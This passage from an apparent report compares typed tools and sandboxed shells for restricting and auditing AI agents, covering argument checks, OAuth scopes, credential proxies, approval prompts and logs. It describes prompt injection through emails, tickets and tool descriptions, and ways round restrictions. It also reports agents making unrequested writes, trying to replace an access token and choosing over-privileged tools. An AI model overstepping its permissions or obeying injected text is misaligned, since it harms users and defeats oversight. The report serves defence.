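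A suitable experiment would give one model in one scaffold the same tasks with 5, 20, 80 and 300 visible tools. Every list would include the tools the task needs, plus others irrelevant to it. Another condition would replace the extra definitions with irrelevant text of the same length, to separate the effect of more choices from that of a longer prompt. The researchers would rotate the order of each list in the same way, then repeat the experiment with similar tools instead of unrelated ones.

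Each task would need perhaps 20 runs per condition, each starting from an identical copy of the environment. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes suitable statistics for the outcomes. McNemar's test compares how many tasks become fully reliable with how many stop being so, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test detects smaller changes, such as a task going from 12 successes to 15. The researchers could compare paths using Yagubyan's sequence similarity and the point at which two runs first differ, which *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measures. They would check for side effects by comparing the complete final state of each environment, including files and sent messages, with the state the task should have produced.

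If pass^5 fell as the tool list grew but the average success rate stayed the same, the longer list would have made the agent less consistent. If the average fell too, the agent might simply have become slightly worse at every task.

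## Which kind of tool set is easier to restrict and audit?

Typed tools make it easier to check each action before it happens. If an agent has a shell, its owner has to rely more on limits around the agent, such as restricted credentials and network access. Typed tools need those limits too, because an agent can do more with them than their names suggest.

### Least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), describe the principle of least privilege, that a program or user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake. It also makes audits easier, because fewer programs could be responsible when someone misuses a privilege. Under this principle, the helpdesk agent would have permission only to read tickets, close the ones older than 90 days and email their owners.

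For agents, the principle applies to all the effects an agent can cause, which can be extensive even when it has few visible tools. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) studied the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail, and found six that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised only reading, but its permissions covered 50 Gmail operations, including deleting email, when 32 would have been enough. A user could not have learned this from the list of tools alone.

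Hiding a tool prevents an agent from using it only if the system also rejects calls to it. Suppose a scaffold drops `close_ticket` from the visible set but still runs any call with that name. The name may still appear earlier in the conversation or in a document, and the model could use it to close tickets anyway. Babu and Iyer's filter, which shows only the next tool, would restrict an agent only if the software also rejected calls to hidden tools.

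Giving an agent access to a tool shouldn't authorize every use of it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are authorized. A schema can confirm that a payout account is text, but not that it belongs to the right merchant. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, which requires a check on every access, would rule out these defaults.

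Developers can't rely on models to use only the privileges a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that, across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a more privileged tool than necessary in over 30 percent of cases.

### Checking the arguments of typed tools

The coding agent in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) has separate tools for reading, writing and editing files. Each takes the file's path as an argument, so a program can easily refuse any path outside the project folder. But the agent's `bash` tool takes a command as a single string, and a program would have to interpret that command to work out which files it affects.

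Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built *Progent*, a system that checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a set of rules. If a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails and send the summary to their own Slack account, the rules might let it read 20 emails and send Slack messages only to that user. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to list what is permitted instead of what is forbidden. An omission from a permitted list makes a legitimate call fail, which someone notices, whereas a gap in a forbidden list lets a harmful call through, perhaps unnoticed.

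A language model writes Progent's rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A conventional program then compares the new rules with the old ones. A change takes effect immediately unless it would allow a call that the old rules did not, in which case it needs approval. In one set of tests, 6 percent of the changes needed approval.

The researchers tested Progent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

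| Benchmark | Agent's model | Without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (office, banking and travel tasks) | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| ASB (ten kinds of agent) | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents still completed about as many of their normal tasks. In these tests, Progent automatically approved every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the requests on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded.

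Shi, He and colleagues also tested a defence that hid the tools a task didn't seem to need. With this defence, more attacks succeeded and the agent completed fewer tasks than with Progent. The helpdesk agent needs `send_email` to write to ticket owners, but the tool also lets it write to anyone else. A rule about the recipient can allow the emails to ticket owners and block the others.

How well argument checks work depends on their rules. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, so the model that wrote the rules allowed them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that hidden instructions could lead that model to relax the rules later. Progent also can't stop an attack that only makes the agent tell its user something false.

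The checking software can also have bugs. Mellafe Zuvic built a checker for payment tools that compares each account with an approved list and each amount with a ceiling. An early version accepted amounts that were not valid numbers. The corrected version blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that could read why its earlier calls had failed. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to show how often it would obstruct ordinary work.

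A developer can go further and build the restrictions into the tools. Saltzer and Schroeder describe protected subsystems, in which only certain programs can access the data directly and everyone else must use those programs. The 100 data-analysis tools that K and colleagues built work this way. They can't change the original data, and they save filtered tables to files instead of showing them to the model. The researchers also removed tools that exposed individual rows, such as one that returned a random sample.

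These restrictions lowered scores, mostly on hard questions. With the tools, gpt-oss-120b scored 97.3 percent on easy questions and 69.6 percent on hard ones, compared with 98.8 and 94.0 percent when it wrote Python. The comparison favours Python somewhat, because K and colleagues kept only questions for which at least four of five models had written working programs and all the working programs agreed. Still, an organisation with medical records might reasonably accept a lower score in return for tighter control.

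### Long permission lists and redundant routes

The owner of a large typed catalogue has many permissions to manage. Services often group operations into permissions called scopes using OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Zhu and colleagues count 247 operations and 84 scopes for Slack. Google Calendar's scopes provide more than one way to authorise 24 of its 37 operations, so withholding one scope may not block an operation. Scope names can also mislead. Outlook's `Mail.Read` allows at least one operation that `Mail.ReadWrite` does not, although its name suggests narrower access.

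MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues built, chooses the scopes for each task. It takes the agent's planned calls and solves

minimize Σ cost(v) × x(v)

where x(v) is 1 if it selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and the selected scopes must cover every planned call. It then asks the user for any scope the agent doesn't have yet. It also checks each call and attaches the user's real credentials itself, so the agent never holds them. This added 1 to 6 percent to the time a task took. When language models chose the scopes instead, they usually granted too much. On tasks that involved several applications, Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices allowed 1.47 times as many operations as MiniScope's, and GPT-5's allowed 1.12 times as many.

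MiniScope measures a scope by the number of operations it allows, which has the same weakness as counting tools. A scope that allows ten kinds of reading counts as larger than one that allows only deletion. Sometimes there is also no single smallest scope. For example, one scope might let the agent read every ticket, while another lets it read and close tickets in one queue. Either is enough for reading that queue, but neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope settles such cases by the number of operations and that its designers don't discuss whether the answer is unique.

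Scopes are also too coarse to replace argument checks. As *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains, a scope can allow an agent to make transfers, but can't limit it to sending $100 to Bob. MiniScope would stop hidden instructions from adding a deletion the user never approved, but not from changing the recipient of an email once the user had allowed the agent to send email. Zhu and colleagues measured permissions, delay and user effort, so their results can't be compared with Progent's attack rates.

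Typed tools from outside parties can also manipulate the agent through their descriptions. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers wrote tool descriptions that diverted calls to services they controlled. Every MCP server a user adds is another source of text that can influence the agent. A bare shell has no third-party tool descriptions, but an agent using it can still read hidden instructions in files and web pages.

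A typed catalogue can also contain a general tool that nobody recognises as one. On 12 tasks in the ServiceNow study, the typed-tool agent needed data that none of its tools could provide. It got the data by creating code that ServiceNow stores and runs on its own servers. The agent could act only through its catalogue, so at least one of its supposedly narrow tools must have accepted code. That code ran with all the privileges of the agent's credential.

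Saltzer and Schroeder write that to find out whether someone can read a file, one has to check both that person's access to the file and whether the person can change the access rules, or change who may change them. An auditor of the ServiceNow catalogue would similarly have to check whether the agent could create something with access that the agent lacked.

### A shell inside a boundary

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* argues that it is better to control a shell agent through its credentials than through a list of allowed commands. An agent that is allowed to use `curl` can send any request its credential permits, and if `curl` is left off the list, the agent can write a short script that sends the same request. A read-only credential blocks changes whichever command the agent uses.

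The researchers, who acknowledge that typed tools are easier to restrict and audit, propose four limits around the shell:

- The agent runs in a container without administrator rights.
- It can use only the files in its own workspace.
- It can connect only to the platform it works on.
- A proxy, which is a program between the agent and the platform, holds the credential and adds it to each request. The proxy can also refuse requests and log them.

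A proxy can add credentials to an agent's requests, so the agent never sees them and can't leak or reuse them. Noyan makes the same argument for withholding credentials in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, and also proposes banning dangerous combinations of permissions. But the agent can still misuse a credential through the proxy. If the proxy adds the helpdesk key to every request, for example, the agent can close every ticket. To limit this, the owner has to list the permitted requests, such as reading tickets and setting a ticket's status to closed, which is much the same work as defining typed tools.

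The ServiceNow researchers argue for giving agents a shell inside a boundary, but they didn't build or test one. In their experiments, agents could read the authentication details in the shell's environment, and none of the tasks involved an attacker.

They did audit the requests that the agents sent. The audit covers about 2,900 runs with each interface, across four models and three platforms. A write is a request to change something:

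| | Typed tools | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one write | 47.4% | 73.0% |
| Writes per task | 1.23 | 3.30 |
| Writes that the platform refused | 2% | 31% |
| Unrequested writes on tasks that only asked for information | 2 of 466 | 9 of 465 |

The terminal agents' extra writes don't show that they were reckless, because these agents completed about twice as many tasks, many of which required a change, and much of the rest of their writing was retries after errors. The typed-tool agents often had no tool for making the change. The last row is a fairer comparison because no task in it required a write, but the numbers are small. If both kinds of agent were equally prone to such writes, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 2 would occur about 7 percent of the time.

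One task was only to get the access token of a news feed. Agents using three of the four models tried to replace the token, which could have cut off anyone using the old one. A read-only credential could have prevented this with either interface.

The audit also found duplicate records that the study's success rates did not show. On 200 tasks that each required one new record, the terminal agent created two records instead of one in two runs. One of those runs still counted as a success because the grader checked only that a matching record existed. The audit covers only what the agents requested, not the final state of each platform.

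### When the boundary fails

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability. A developer who tires of this may open more of the network or the file system than the agent needs. Keeping powerful credentials off the machine is therefore safer, because an agent that gets through such a gap has less to use.

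A security boundary can also leave some tools unchecked. Progent, for example, can run as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers, but it then can't check built-in tools that bypass those servers, as Shi, He and colleagues acknowledge.

### Approval prompts

People stop paying attention when they are asked to approve each action, which weakens what seems like the simplest safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97 percent of the tool's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are probably for safe commands.

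Hyrax recounts stronger evidence from a test by Anthropic, in which testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Their rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and its rate stayed steady. If its misses were independent, there would still be a 69 percent chance that at least one of ten dangerous commands got past it. A classifier therefore reviews commands better than a tired person does, but it can't replace limits on what a command can do.

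Shell commands can be especially hard to review. Hightower (2026), who writes about building agents, describes approval requests for eight-line commands that look like random characters. People may be better at reviewing a description of the whole job. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands, although some may reject a safe plan because they want something else.

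Fewer permission prompts might also help. MiniScope asks the user to approve a scope rather than each operation, and saves the answer if the user wants. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, simulated users had to confirm 18 to 60 percent of them, depending on how cautious they were. One simulated user needed a quarter as many confirmations as when each operation required a separate decision. The drawback is that each approval covers more actions.

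### Fifty tickets as a reviewer sees them

Suppose the helpdesk agent has 50 old tickets to close. With typed tools, the log has a search followed by 100 calls like these:

```
close_ticket  ticket_id=4812                   closed
send_email    to=ana@example.com  ticket 4812  sent
close_ticket  ticket_id=4815                   closed
send_email    to=raj@example.com  ticket 4815  sent
```

Anyone can read a line of this log, and a short program can check all of it. The program would confirm that the agent closed exactly the 50 tickets in the search results and sent one email to each ticket's owner. If instructions hidden in a ticket had led the agent to email a customer's details to a stranger, the program would find a 51st email. The details would already have been sent, so the email tool also needs an argument check that limits recipients to ticket owners. Asking a person to approve each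 call would be a poor substitute, because the bad email might be the 70th prompt, and by that point the testers in Anthropic's study were blocking about one dangerous command in 20.

With a shell, the reviewer gets one request to run the nine-line script from the start of this report. A reviewer who knows shell commands can see that it applies the same rule to every ticket. The ticket text never reaches the model, so instructions hidden in a ticket can't change what the agent does next. But the script doesn't show which tickets it will close, and an unwanted extra line could affect anything the credential and the machine give access to. The reviewer could ask for the list of tickets first, then approve the list and the script together.

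The script's output is a poor audit record. It prints `closed 4812` only after the email command succeeds, so if that command fails, the ticket is closed but missing from the output. A log kept by the helpdesk or by a credential proxy would show all 50 closures. The log should be outside the agent's reach, since Saltzer and Schroeder warn that a clever attacker can erase the record of a break-in.

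The main safeguards apply differently to the two versions of the job:

| Safeguard | 100 typed calls | One script | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument checks | Can test each ticket's age and each email's recipient | See one long string, unless a proxy checks each request | The rules may be wrong or incomplete |
| Approval prompts | 100 short prompts | One prompt that takes expertise to read | The reviewer may approve without reading |
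| Sandbox | Matters less if the tools run on other machines | Protects other files and programs | The agent can still misuse the helpdesk |
| Network limits | Apply to the software that runs the tools | Block connections to other sites | Data can leave through a permitted service, such as email |
| Credential proxy | Often unnecessary, because the tools can hold the key | Keeps the key out of the script | The agent can misuse any request the proxy accepts |
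| Logs | 100 readable entries, plus the search | One command, plus each request if the helpdesk or a proxy records it | They reveal harm only after it happens |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging safeguards by the attacks they stop and by how often they block legitimate work. A network limit could easily do both here. If the sandbox allows connections only to the helpdesk, the script can close all 50 tickets but can't email their owners. If the email command reports those failures, the script prints nothing, and the agent may conclude that it closed no tickets. A trial run on one ticket in the sandbox would expose the problem before it affected the other 49.
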